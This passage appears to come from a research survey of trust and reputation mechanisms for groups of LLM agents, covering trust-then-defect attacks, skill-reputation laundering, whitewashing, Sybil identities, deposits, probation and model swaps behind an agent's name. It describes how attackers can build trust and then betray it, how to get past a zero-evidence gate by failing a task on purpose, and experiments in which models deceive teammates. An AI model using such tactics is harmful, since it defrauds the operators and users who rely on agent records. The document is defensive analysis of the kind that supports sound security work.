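These figures count checks of every teammate, and the others presumably made few mistakes on such easy arithmetic, so the fall reflects growing trust in the whole team rather than in D alone. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked D's puzzle in only about one game in five, because the models tended to start with the first two puzzles and D always held the fourth.

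After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team as before. Opus made more checks than it did with a reliable D, Sonnet made the same number, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did without memory. D was right in all ten later games, but that didn't restore the trust that most of these models gave a partner with a clean record.

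Failures in the middle of a run are closer to a trust-then-defect attack. In one condition, D was right for three games, wrong for two, and then right again. Opus averaged 2.51 checks in the games where D was right, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages include the three games before the first failure, so they only roughly show how much checking increased afterwards. Both models still checked far less than they did without memory.

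Agents that trusted more also did better. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition, from 3.80 coins per agent when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, and 99% of its agents' deaths occurred because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a good safety policy. That is reasonable where delay is harmful, but the game's rules favour trust. The failures were also scripted at fixed points, while a traitor would choose to fail in the games where failure did the most harm.

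### Two failures together or apart

The timing of failures affected whom the models checked. Chen tested three timings for D's two failures and reported full figures for the two Claude models. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D and Opus 53%. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the shares were 24% for Sonnet and 37% for Opus. Each model made almost the same number of checks in both cases, about 2.1 for Sonnet and 2.2 for Opus.

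Chen attributes this to the running summary that agents carry from one game to the next, since two failures in a row are easier to summarise as "D is unreliable". But when the adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than when D's failures were separated. That figure is low partly because it includes the three games before D first failed. It may also matter that D's failures in games 1 and 2 came before it had any good record, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adjacency.

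A Beta score without forgetting would be the same for both arrangements. A Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would end the 11 games slightly lower after the separated failures, at 0.79 instead of 0.80, because one of them is more recent. The Claude models instead reacted less to the separated failures. An on-off attacker could exploit this by spacing out its betrayals.

A partner's good record before it failed made Opus less suspicious but seems to have made GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more suspicious. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at the partner when it had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% when it had failed in games 1 and 2. The shares were 92% and 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later failures were also three games more recent, which could explain some of the extra suspicion.

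Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the condition with a reliable D five times. That was enough to estimate the large falls in checking, but the differences between schedules and models are much less certain.

### Agents that choose when to betray

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied agents that could plan a betrayal. Copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon, in which a secret "evil" minority tries to sabotage a "good" majority. Players propose and vote on teams for up to five missions. Good players on a team must support the mission, while evil players may support or sabotage it. The good side needs three successful missions, but the evil side can still win after that by guessing which player is Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

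An evil player can support early missions to earn trust and sabotage a later one. This happened in 9 of the 12 five-player games where the models used medium or high reasoning effort, and in none of the 6 matched games at low effort. Ellawela's main comparison instead uses 76 other low-effort games, where the rate was 36%. The tactic was slightly more common at medium effort than at high effort, so the results don't show that more reasoning always leads to more of it. The instructions told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a trust-then-defect attack when its role calls for one, but not that it would do so unprompted.

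Most of the agents also remembered earlier games. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote observations about the other players for later games. After game 20 of a 50-game series with the same five players, Ellawela counted the favourable words in these notes. In the remaining 30 games, the two most praised players joined 150 approved teams, compared with 103 for the two least praised.

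This 46% difference is striking because past conduct could not predict whether a player would be evil in the next game. The game assigned roles at random each time, and every player ran on the same model. Some of the difference may come from the roles these four players happened to draw, but some agents do seem to have relied on records when choosing a team. One warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

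Attackers can also model how their targets' trust changes. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant secretly working against a team of humans learned a model of how the members' trust in one another developed, and used it to manipulate their group decisions. It harmed the team with each of two trust models. Such an attacker could time its attack for when its influence was greatest, which neither the Flip test nor Chen's scripted partner could do.

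Some attacks work without a track record. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested fabricated financial news on a GPT-4o mini trading agent. One false claim always succeeded when it included a word indicating its source and always failed without that word, so the agent seems to have trusted the label. Success also depended on how agents communicated. When one central agent combined the others' reports, the attack succeeded in at most 9% of runs, even though the false story reached another agent every time. When the agents debated instead, the same story became an apparent consensus.

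In Avalon, the traitors won 40 of 60 games when the agents remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when they didn't, so memory did not clearly help the traitors. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction a defender would want. After every game, the agents learned who had betrayed them, which is better feedback than most groups of agents get.

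## Can a record in one skill buy trust in another?

An agent's record covers only the tasks it has done, and the next task may be of a different kind. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an online seller with 198 good sales of $1 SIM cards and two bad sales of $700 iPhones, whose overall score is still 0.99. This is a case of value imbalance, but the products differ as well as the prices. An honest agent's overall score can mislead in the same way if the agent is good at one kind of task and bad at another.

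The alternative is skill-conditional trust, which gives each agent a separate score for each skill. Xia and Wang (2026) studied it in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, using published logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands in simulated consumer apps. The logs cover 14 agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model). The best agent for phone tasks ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The best agents for Venmo payments and for Spotify both ran on GPT-4o, but with different scaffolds. An operator with only one score per agent would send all three kinds of task to the same agent.

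### Too few trials per skill

Separate scores for each skill need more data. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its observed success rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points after 24 trials and 20 points after four. Many agents have shorter records than that. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 feedback records on one blockchain, 4.3 on another and 6.8 on a third. Reviewers can tag each record with what it measures, but they make up their own tags and scales. Under the tag "review", for example, some seem to have rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, and the registry's standard summary simply averages the numbers.

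*DART* and *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) both describe each agent with a list of skill levels and one overall reputation score. The skill levels help match agents to tasks, but a reputation earned in one skill still counts in all the others.

Another solution is to borrow evidence from related skills. Under *ReputationPro*, a buyer who wants a newly released Canon camera can check the seller's record with other Canon cameras, or with digital cameras in general. *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ipeirotis, 2016) tested models that predict a contractor's performance from feedback in each category of work. On over a million tasks from the freelance site oDesk, these models were up to 25% more accurate than baselines that used feedback alone.

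It is reasonable to trust a language model in one skill based on its record in another, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation of 0.82 between scores on eight benchmarks. Some of this correlation reflects progress over time, since later models are better at nearly everything. The link may also be weakening. A single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four later models. Both samples are very small.

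Some skills have little to do with each other. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, note that you may trust a mechanic with your car but not with heart surgery. They argue that if nobody knows how a new context affects an agent's reliability, we should treat its trustworthiness there as completely uncertain instead of reusing its score from another context.

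### The pooled estimate

Xia and Wang estimate an agent's competence in a skill with a weighted average of its results in all skills:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, n_j\, o_j}{\sum_j w_j\, n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of trials the agent has had in skill $j$, and $o_j$ is its average score in them. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for the skill being estimated, $\beta$ for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones. The coupling strength $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a trial in a related skill counts.

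Suppose an agent has succeeded in one of two bill-splitting tasks and in 18 of 20 payment tasks. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the 20 payment tasks count as two trials, and the estimate for bill-splitting is

$$\frac{1 + 0.1 \times 18}{2 + 0.1 \times 20} = 0.70$$

It would be 0.50 without borrowing and 0.86 with $\beta$ at 1. If every weight is 1, including those between unrelated skills, the formula gives one overall score.

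The operator sends each task to the agent with the highest estimated competence in the skill the task requires. Xia and Wang evaluate these choices by routing regret, which is the difference in true competence between the best agent for a skill and the chosen one, averaged over skills.

### When borrowing helps

In a simulation with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing evidence from other skills helped when agents varied widely, had few trials per skill, and tended to be good or bad at related skills together. With one trial per skill and large differences between agents, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with separate scores. One overall score was good enough when agents were similar, and separate scores worked well when there were plenty of trials.

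Borrowing between uncorrelated skills increased regret by 0.018. To avoid this, Xia and Wang also tried an adaptive version, which estimates the correlations from the agents' results and borrows only where they are positive. It never did worse than separate scores. Xia and Wang set $\beta$ to 0.1 because higher values barely reduced regret further.

AppWorld is much less favourable to borrowing. Two agents' scores in a skill typically differed by 0.22 on AppWorld, compared with about 0.6 in the simulated case above, and each agent also had an average of 24 trials per app. Xia and Wang found that the best single agent averaged 0.743, while using the best agent for each app averaged 0.784. This gain of 0.041 comes from treating skills separately. The paper doesn't measure the gain from borrowing on real agents.

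Even the 0.041 is probably too high, because Xia and Wang used the same logs to choose the best agents and to score them. If 14 equally good agents each succeeded at random on half of the tasks, picking the best agent for each app afterwards would appear to beat the best overall agent by roughly 10 percentage points. Real agents differ in ability and find the same tasks hard, which reduces this effect, but some of the measured gain may still be luck.

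The table shows the gain for the standard tasks, for each difficulty level within them, and for a separate, harder set.

| AppWorld tasks | Trials per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all levels | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Standard, level 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard, level 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard, level 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
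| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang attribute the larger gains to lower correlation between apps. But those gains also come from the smallest samples, where luck most affects which agent looks best, so the table can't separate the two explanations.

### How one good result captures a skill

An attacker can exploit borrowing by building a record in an easy skill to get tasks in another skill that it can't do. Suppose it has completed $B$ tasks in the easy skill with an average score of $o$, and has never attempted the target skill. Its estimate for the target skill is then

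$$\frac{\beta B\,o}{\beta B} = o$$

Both $\beta$ and $B$ cancel, so the estimate equals the attacker's score in the easy skill. A single success there gives the attacker an estimate of 100% in a skill it has never tried. Limiting the number of easy tasks or reducing the coupling $\beta$ makes no difference unless the limit is zero.

Xia and Wang tested the attack by adding invented records to the AppWorld logs. The easy skill was note-taking and the target was phone tasks. The 14 real agents' scores in these two skills correlated at 0.86, so using an agent's record in one to judge it in the other looked justified. Before the attack, the operator sent phone tasks to the best agent and regret was zero. Afterwards, the operator sent them to an attacker with no phone skill, and regret rose to 0.94. The 0.94 seems to cover phone tasks alone, since an average over all seven apps would be much lower.

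They tried four kinds of attacker with $\beta$ at 0.1:

| Attacker | Record | Did it get the phone tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Launderer | 24 perfect note-taking tasks, no phone tasks | Yes |
| Whitewasher | A new identity with 8 perfect note-taking tasks | Yes |
| Sybil | 24 note-taking tasks divided among up to six identities | Yes |
| Sleeper | 24 note-taking tasks and some phone tasks | No |

Dividing the record among several identities didn't weaken the attack, because each identity needs only one success. The sleeper failed because its poor results in phone tasks counted against it. Despite its name, it was an incompetent agent, not a competent one waiting to betray the operator. So none of these tests covers a trust-then-defect attack by an agent that can do the target task.

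The launderer also distorted the comparison an operator might use to decide whether separate scores are worthwhile. For the note-taking and phone pair, the honest agents' records showed a gain of 0.19 from choosing by skill. Including the launderer turned this into an apparent loss of 0.06, because its perfect note-taking record made it look like the best agent overall. An operator who then went back to one overall score would be no safer, since the launderer's overall score would also be 100%.

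Verifying records doesn't stop this attack, because a launderer's record can be completely genuine. The mistake is to use it as evidence about another skill. Verification does help against agents that exaggerate their own quality, which Prakash (2026) studied in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*. Choosing agents by their claims gave worse results than choosing at random (an average of 8.90 against 9.30 in a test with real Claude models), while choosing by verified quality was nearly optimal.

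### Four defences

Xia and Wang tried four defences against the launderer and the whitewasher:

- Adaptive coupling failed because the honest agents' scores in the two skills really were correlated, so the operator still borrowed between them.
- A cap on borrowed evidence failed for the same reason as a lower $\beta$. When an agent has no other evidence, even a small borrowed amount determines the whole estimate.
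- A detector flagged agents with a perfect record in the easy skill and none in the target skill. It caught every attacker without a false alarm, but flagging them didn't stop them from getting tasks.
- A zero-evidence gate, which refuses to borrow for an agent with no trials in the target skill, reduced the regret from both attacks to zero.

The detector's perfect result may not carry over to an open market. All 14 honest agents had attempted the same tasks, so none of them was new to phone tasks. In an open market, an honest agent with a perfect note-taking record could apply for its first phone task, and the detector would flag it too. The gate has a similar drawback that the experiment couldn't measure. It blocks borrowed evidence for honest agents that have never tried a skill, where that evidence would matter most.

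The first two failures depend on a flaw in the formula, which has no prior and so treats one success as proof of perfection. Adding the Beta score's imaginary success and failure to the attacker's record changes its estimate to

$$\frac{\beta B + 1}{\beta B + 2}$$

Now $\beta$ and $B$ don't cancel. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one perfect note-taking task gives an estimate of 0.52 for phone tasks, and 24 give 0.77. The attacker would need more than 80 such tasks to overtake an honest agent with an estimate of 0.90. A cap would also work. If borrowed evidence counted for at most two successes, the attacker's estimate could not exceed 0.75. Xia and Wang didn't test a prior, so their result that only the gate works applies to their formula, not to borrowing in general.

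### Getting past the gate

The gate opens once an agent has attempted the target skill, even if it failed. An attacker can therefore fail one phone task deliberately and then outweigh the failure with note-taking successes. Its estimate after $m$ failures is

$$\frac{\beta B}{\beta B + m}$$

With one failure, the attacker got the phone tasks only after 64 perfect note-taking tasks, which gave it an estimate of 0.86. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough. The formula implies that two failures require twice as many successes as one, and the number keeps rising with further failures, but an attacker has no reason to fail more than once.

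Xia and Wang consider this a lot of work for the attacker. It is much more than a single task, but 64 easy tasks may be little work for an automated agent compared with what it could steal in one payment. They also point out that the attack takes more work when the honest agents are better at the target skill, because the attacker has to reach a higher estimate.

This burden falls only on an attacker that can't do the target task. A competent attacker can complete one phone task honestly, which opens the gate and leaves its estimate at 100%. The operator could require ten direct trials, but honest agents would need ten too, and borrowing would then help them little.

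The experiments also replayed old logs without running any models. The 14 agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and the best of them completed 49% of the standard tasks. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple scaffold on the same tasks, so today's agents may differ less from one another. A program checked every result, which isn't possible for skills such as writing or translation. Xia and Wang also assigned each task to its main app, even if the task involved several, and did not treat difficulty or stakes as separate skills.

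### From easy tasks to hard ones

An agent might use a record on easy tasks to get hard ones. The same formula suggests that if the operator treats easy and hard tasks as related skills, or as a single skill, an agent that has done only easy tasks gets the same estimate for hard ones. This is an inference that Xia and Wang didn't test.

That estimate can be far too high even for an honest agent. Wang and colleagues report that on AppWorld, GPT-5.1 completed 86% of the easiest tasks and 44% of the hardest. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90% to 46%, and GPT-4.1 from 84% to 41%. The drop was proportionally larger in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, where Grok-4 fell from 34% on easy tasks to 7% on hard ones and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 37% to 8%. Gemini 3 Flash still completed 32% of the hard tasks.

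Differences in task difficulty matter when comparing agents that have done different tasks. Choosing by success rate alone would give a hard task to an agent that completed 86% of its easy tasks over one that completed 60% of its hard tasks, even if the first would succeed on hard tasks only 44% of the time.

A better estimate takes difficulty into account. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a method from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the gap between an agent's ability $a$ and a task's difficulty $d$:

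$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Based on GPT-5.1's results, the hardest AppWorld tasks are about 2 points above the easiest on this scale. Adjusting DeepSeek-V3's record on the easiest tasks for that gap predicts a success rate of about 53% on the hardest. This is still higher than its actual 46%, but much closer than the 90% predicted from its record on the easiest tasks alone.

A correction for difficulty assumes that the agent tries equally hard on every task, so it can't predict a deliberate betrayal. An operator could also apply the gate to stakes, for example by treating payments above $1,000 as a separate skill that requires direct evidence. An attacker with only small payments on its record would then have to handle a large one before the small ones counted toward trust with large payments. But an attacker that can handle large payments could complete the first one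 honestly and steal the second.

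## How should an agent with no record be treated?

An agent can't build a record in a skill until somebody gives it a first task, so an operator has to decide how far to trust agents it knows nothing about. An agent whose score is lower than a newcomer's can get the newcomer's score by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. For example, if newcomers start at 0.5 and names are free, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.3 can restart at 0.5. As long as the operator can't distinguish genuine newcomers from returning cheats, trusting newcomers more helps them get a first task (the cold-start problem) but also makes whitewashing more rewarding.

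Strict treatment of newcomers can also lower a group's accuracy. Suppose two honest agents are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and the group settles ties at random. The group is then right 80% of the time. Adding a third, equally accurate honest agent with an equal vote raises this to about 90%. If the third agent is instead a saboteur that always gives the wrong answer, accuracy falls to 64%. Giving a newcomer an equal vote therefore raises expected accuracy if the chance that it is honest exceeds about 62%. That chance depends partly on the operator's policy, because a generous start attracts more returning cheats.

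### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe both sides of the trade-off in online support groups. One woman invented an eating disorder to win sympathy, and when the group found her out, she told new stories in other groups. Elsewhere, parents of premature babies discovered an impostor and began checking that members really had premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

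In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, new players replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Players can look up everything done under a name, but they can't tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

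If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, and defect only against someone who had broken this rule in the previous round. If players can change names at will, a cheater can escape punishment by taking a new one. Players could instead all stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter cheating, but one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for everybody.

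A more robust arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, so a player who cheats and changes names must pay the dues again. When 10% of the players leave each round, established players need to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to cancel the gain from cheating. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 on average in its first round, slightly more than a round of cooperation is worth. It recovers half of this later by collecting dues from others. The other half is a loss to society, because each defection costs the victim 2 and gives the defector only 1 extra. If mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is

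$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

or about 0.95 in this case, compared with 1 under permanent names.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers that cheating and returning as a newcomer is unprofitable. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on low-stake dealings is less efficient, because they lose the value of larger dealings and nobody else gains it.

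The 5% loss is for a game in which cheating gains an agent only as much as one round of cooperation. The necessary dues grow with the gain from cheating, so for an agent that could steal a thousand times its fee, they could exceed everything it would earn over an honest career.

### How free re-entry changes the profit condition

If a betrayal ends an agent's career, it is profitable when the gain exceeds $v/(1-d)$, where $v$ is the agent's pay per round and $d$ its discount factor. Now suppose the agent can return free under a new name, works $n$ rounds unpaid, and then earns $v$ per round as before. It loses its pay only for the round of the betrayal and the $n$ rounds after it, so the threshold falls to

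$$\frac{v\,(1-d^{\,n+1})}{1-d}$$

| Discount factor | Career ends | Returns after 20 unpaid rounds | Returns after 5 unpaid rounds | Returns with no unpaid rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2v | 2.0v | 2.0v | v |
| 0.95 | 20v | 13.2v | 5.3v | v |
| 0.99 | 100v | 19.0v | 5.9v | v |

Patience, which normally makes an agent easier to deter, hardly helps when the agent can return after five unpaid rounds, because it can never lose more than six rounds' pay. The code reviewer that earns $2 a review at a discount factor of 0.95 would refuse a $30 bribe if it stood to lose its whole career, worth $40. With free re-entry after five unpaid rounds, it would lose only $10.60, so it takes the bribe. It would also take another each time it returned, because $30 every six rounds is worth about $113 to it, compared with $40 for honest work.

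An entry fee paid upfront raises the threshold by the full amount of the fee. Raising the threshold from 5.3v back to 20v would require a fee of 14.7v, which is exactly what a new career is worth to someone about to begin it, so an honest newcomer would gain nothing by joining. Longer unpaid service also reduces the value of an honest newcomer's career, by 23% for five unpaid rounds and 64% for twenty.

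The gain from betrayal may also grow with an agent's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles more money as its record improves. The agent earns a percentage fee on that money and could steal a share of it. When reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting if that share exceeds the fee divided by $1-d$, where $d$ is the agent's discount factor. In the paper's main example, the fee is 6% and the agent can steal 70%. If $d$ is 0.95, future fees are worth 120% of the money handled, so a better reputation restrains the agent. If $d$ is 0.9, they are worth only 60%, so a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting.

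Gatta and colleagues also find that betrayal is generally more attractive when an agent can keep its name and much of its record than when it has to start again from almost nothing. Being strict with newcomers therefore achieves little if established agents keep most of their standing after a betrayal.

### Starting values in published systems

The system in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* starts every agent at 0.5 by default, and so does the Beta score. The effect of this number depends on the weighting formula. If the score is the weight, a newcomer has half the influence of an agent with a perfect score, and any agent below 0.5 gains by re-entering as a newcomer. With log-odds weights, a score of 0.5 gives no influence on yes-or-no questions, so re-entry only lets an agent escape a negative weight. On four-way questions, a newcomer would need to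 start at 0.25, the success rate of random guessing, to have no influence.

Multiplicative weights are a poor fit for a group that agents can join midway. Every agent starts with a weight of 1 and weights only fall, so a newcomer starting at 1 would outrank every agent that had ever made a mistake. At a learning rate of 0.1, the newcomer would have almost three times the weight of an agent with ten complete errors. The method's guarantee on total losses also applies to a fixed set of agents.

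*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts agents at full trust, a score of 1.0. It defends groups of LLM agents against members that behave well until triggered. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role, no memory of past work and a clean trust score. This makes sense if the malicious instructions were in the agent's memory. If the fault is in the underlying model, the copy will have it too, and the system will have whitewashed a faulty agent by giving it a clean score.

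Full initial trust is more reasonable when one operator launches every agent, because outsiders then can't create new names. In an open market with full initial trust, any agent with a blemish on its record would gain by returning under a new name.

A low starting score reduces what an agent gains by whitewashing, which means shedding a bad record by rejoining under a new identity. But *Attacks and Defences* points out that a low score also makes newcomers look like agents the system has demoted, unless the system also counts each agent's past interactions. An operator that keeps this count can reserve some trial tasks for agents with no record, but whitewashers can claim those tasks too, since their new identities have no record.

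### Fees, deposits and one name per person

No experiment with groups of LLM agents has directly compared the ways of admitting newcomers. The arguments for each rely on theory and a few tests of individual measures.

Entry fees waste less than dues because the money only changes hands. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the fees among current members, so that on average each gets back what it paid. Members might then stay just to collect their share, while those who expected to leave soon would lose money. If the organiser keeps the fees instead, the fees can exclude poorer participants without stopping richer cheats. In one example, rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee must be at least 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor player's whole career is worth only 10.

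A deposit is cheaper for honest newcomers because they get it back. It deters betrayal from the first task, when the agent has no reputation to lose. Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable bonds only in a footnote, where they object that a central authority must decide who has misbehaved. This objection is weaker for LLM agents if the system already has a judge.

The market simulated by Lei and colleagues gives some evidence for deposits. Sellers could clear their ratings for free, and without deposits they did so 10.6 times per run, about once per seller, even though everything sold regardless of ratings and a clean record earned them nothing. In 43% of probes, sellers said they would sell poor goods at the start, when buyers knew nothing about the sellers. With the $8 deposit, a false claim becomes less profitable than an honest sale once buyers successfully challenge more than one false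 claim in four. The option to post a deposit greatly reduced counterfeit sales in the main experiment, but not when sellers received a message that competitors were cutting prices. In that case, counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with the option and 9.8 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Deposits cost honest agents money in two ways. First, the agents lose the use of the deposit, a cost that Gatta and colleagues include in their model. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of two cents a round for each dollar locked up, a deposit of one eighth of the money handled is enough to stop the temptation to defect from growing with reputation. Second, the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly fails an honest agent on 2% of tasks, a $10,000 deposit costs that agent an average of $200 a task, which is far too much for a reviewer that earns $2.

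Friedman and Resnick prefer a different remedy, in which an intermediary gives each person only one name for a given community. Others refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one, so a cheat can't start over under a new name, and honest newcomers can be fully trusted from the start. The intermediary doesn't have to reveal who is behind a name. A name that covers more activities makes people more accountable, but also makes it easier to link activities they would rather keep separate. For LLM agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or firm behind them, since one developer can launch thousands of agents.

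### Vouching

An established agent can vouch for a newcomer that has no money for a deposit, putting its own reputation at risk instead. The sponsor may also have information about the newcomer that the operator lacks. For example, a developer's existing agent could vouch for the developer's next one.

*Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for markets in which AI agents buy services, builds personalised ratings from payment records. Other buyers' choices play a role similar to that of formal sponsors, which the system lacks. A new provider stays unrated for a buyer until at least one "co-user", another buyer connected to that buyer through shared providers, has paid the new provider. Some buyer therefore still has to take the risk of paying an unrated provider first. New buyers have no co-users and may have to start from a curated list of providers.

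A sponsor's pledge is worth no more than the reputation behind it, so an agent whose whole career is worth 20v can't credibly back a newcomer that could steal 1,000v. A sponsor could also pledge the same reputation to fifty newcomers at once unless the system locks up each pledge until the newcomer has proved itself. A traitor with a good record can vouch for its own new identities, and *Attacks and Defences* warns that attackers can use stolen accounts to do the same. Requiring a sponsor would also exclude honest newcomers that don't know any established agents.

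### Probation

A newcomer can also work for a while on tasks with known answers before its answers count. This can screen out incompetent agents if the tasks are hard enough. Suppose the operator admits only agents that get 20 tasks in a row right. A weak agent passes 36% of the time if the tasks are so easy that it gets 95% of them right, but only about one time in a million if they are hard enough that it gets half of them right.

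Neither version tests what the agent will do once it has influence. A capable enough attacker can pass both, and then has the same perfect record of 20 answers that let the attacker in the three-agent example outvote two honest agents. Probation on easy items thus lets a trust-then-defect attacker build the record it needs with little effort. An LLM agent may need only a few minutes to answer them, so a whitewasher can repeat the test under every new name.

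An operator can reduce this danger by using probation only to decide whether to admit an agent, and giving the agent no voting weight for its probation answers. The agent would then have to earn its weight on tasks where good work has real value. But honest newcomers would also go longer with little influence.

Test tasks with known answers are also a wasteful form of dues, because they produce nothing useful. It would be better to give the newcomer real tasks that an established agent is also doing, and to act only on the established agent's answers. The newcomer's answers would at least provide a second opinion. The operator would pay for the extra computation, and would still need a way to decide which agent was right when they disagreed.

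### Deliberate trials of untested agents

A system that always picks the agent with the best score may never discover a better newcomer. An upper-confidence-bound rule addresses this by adding a bonus to the score of any agent it has rarely tried. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, apply such a rule to LLM agents, which all start with a reputation of 0.5. Leaving out the price each agent charges, the system picks the agents with the highest values of

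$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's reputation, $n_i$ is how often the system has chosen it, and $N$ is the total number of choices so far. After 100 choices, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 that the system has chosen 50 times has a value of 1.33. One with a reputation of 0.5 and only two trials has 2.65, so it goes first. If its reputation stays at 0.5, it keeps its priority until it has had about 14 trials.

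On programming problems, the system chose three agents from a pool of 18 and solved 93%, compared with 88% for the best of the other systems. On logic puzzles, it chose five agents and solved 71%, compared with 66%. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and were prompted to perform at low, medium or high ability. Lou and colleagues did not run their system without the bonus, so the results don't show how much the deliberate trials contributed. The experiments included no agents that joined late or returned under a new name.

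Two details of the design would help an attacker. First, Lou and colleagues describe agents with a reputation above 0.9 as exempt from further reputation checks, though their pseudocode seems to keep updating the scores. An agent with perfect marks passes 0.9 after 16 tasks, and if the exemption is real, it could then betray the group without losing reputation. Second, the penalty for bad work seems to be reversed. Lou and colleagues say that lower marks should bring larger penalties, but as printed, the penalty is proportional to the task score, so an agent loses 5% of its reputation for an answer marked 0.5 and nothing for one marked zero.

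Any rule of this kind has a more basic problem when new identities are free. The bonus for an untried agent is unlimited, so each new identity is certain to get a task soon. That is sensible for a fixed pool, where each agent needs only one such trial. If attackers can keep creating identities, the trials never end, and a saboteur may need only one. The operator can limit the damage by trying new agents only on low-stakes tasks or on tasks where it will use another agent's answer.

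## Does a record stay attached to the agent that earned it?

Besides whitewashing, where an old agent takes a new name, a new agent can take over an old name and inherit its record. Suppose a code reviewer gets 95 of 100 reviews right, which gives it a Beta score of 0.94. Its operator then switches it to a cheaper model that is right only 60% of the time. The new model starts with the old model's score, and after 72 more reviews the score is still about 0.80.

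### What can change behind a name

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) divides an LLM agent into separately replaceable parts: the model, the program that coordinates its work, its system prompt, its stored memory, the tools it can use and the context of the current task. An agent's name usually belongs to an account, a web address or a digital wallet rather than to any of these parts, so it stays the same when they change.

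An agent can change without its operator's knowledge. Companies that provide models often update them without notice, so an agent can start behaving differently although its operator changed nothing. Outsiders can also alter an agent's memory. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, ordinary-looking queries planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate. The process that answers a call can change too. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined 147 logs of agents at work. In 45 of them, agents repeated failed calls without checking that the same endpoint replied.

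Other changes are deliberate. A new system prompt can make the same model behave very differently. New tools can increase the harm an agent could do without affecting its accuracy, as when a reviewer that could only comment on code gains permission to publish it. The operator can also sell the account to someone else.

Most of these changes are innocent, and many improve the agent, so its old record underrates it. But they also make a trust-then-defect attack easier. An attacker can earn the record with an expensive model and then run a cheap or malicious one under the same name, so it no longer needs a single agent that can both do good work and defect on command.

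### One model or one owner behind many names

Most of the products in a 2025 index of AI agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Agents with different names may therefore make the same mistakes, which is why some voting systems cap the total weight of any group of clones. A single update to a shared model can also make many agents' records out of date on the same day.

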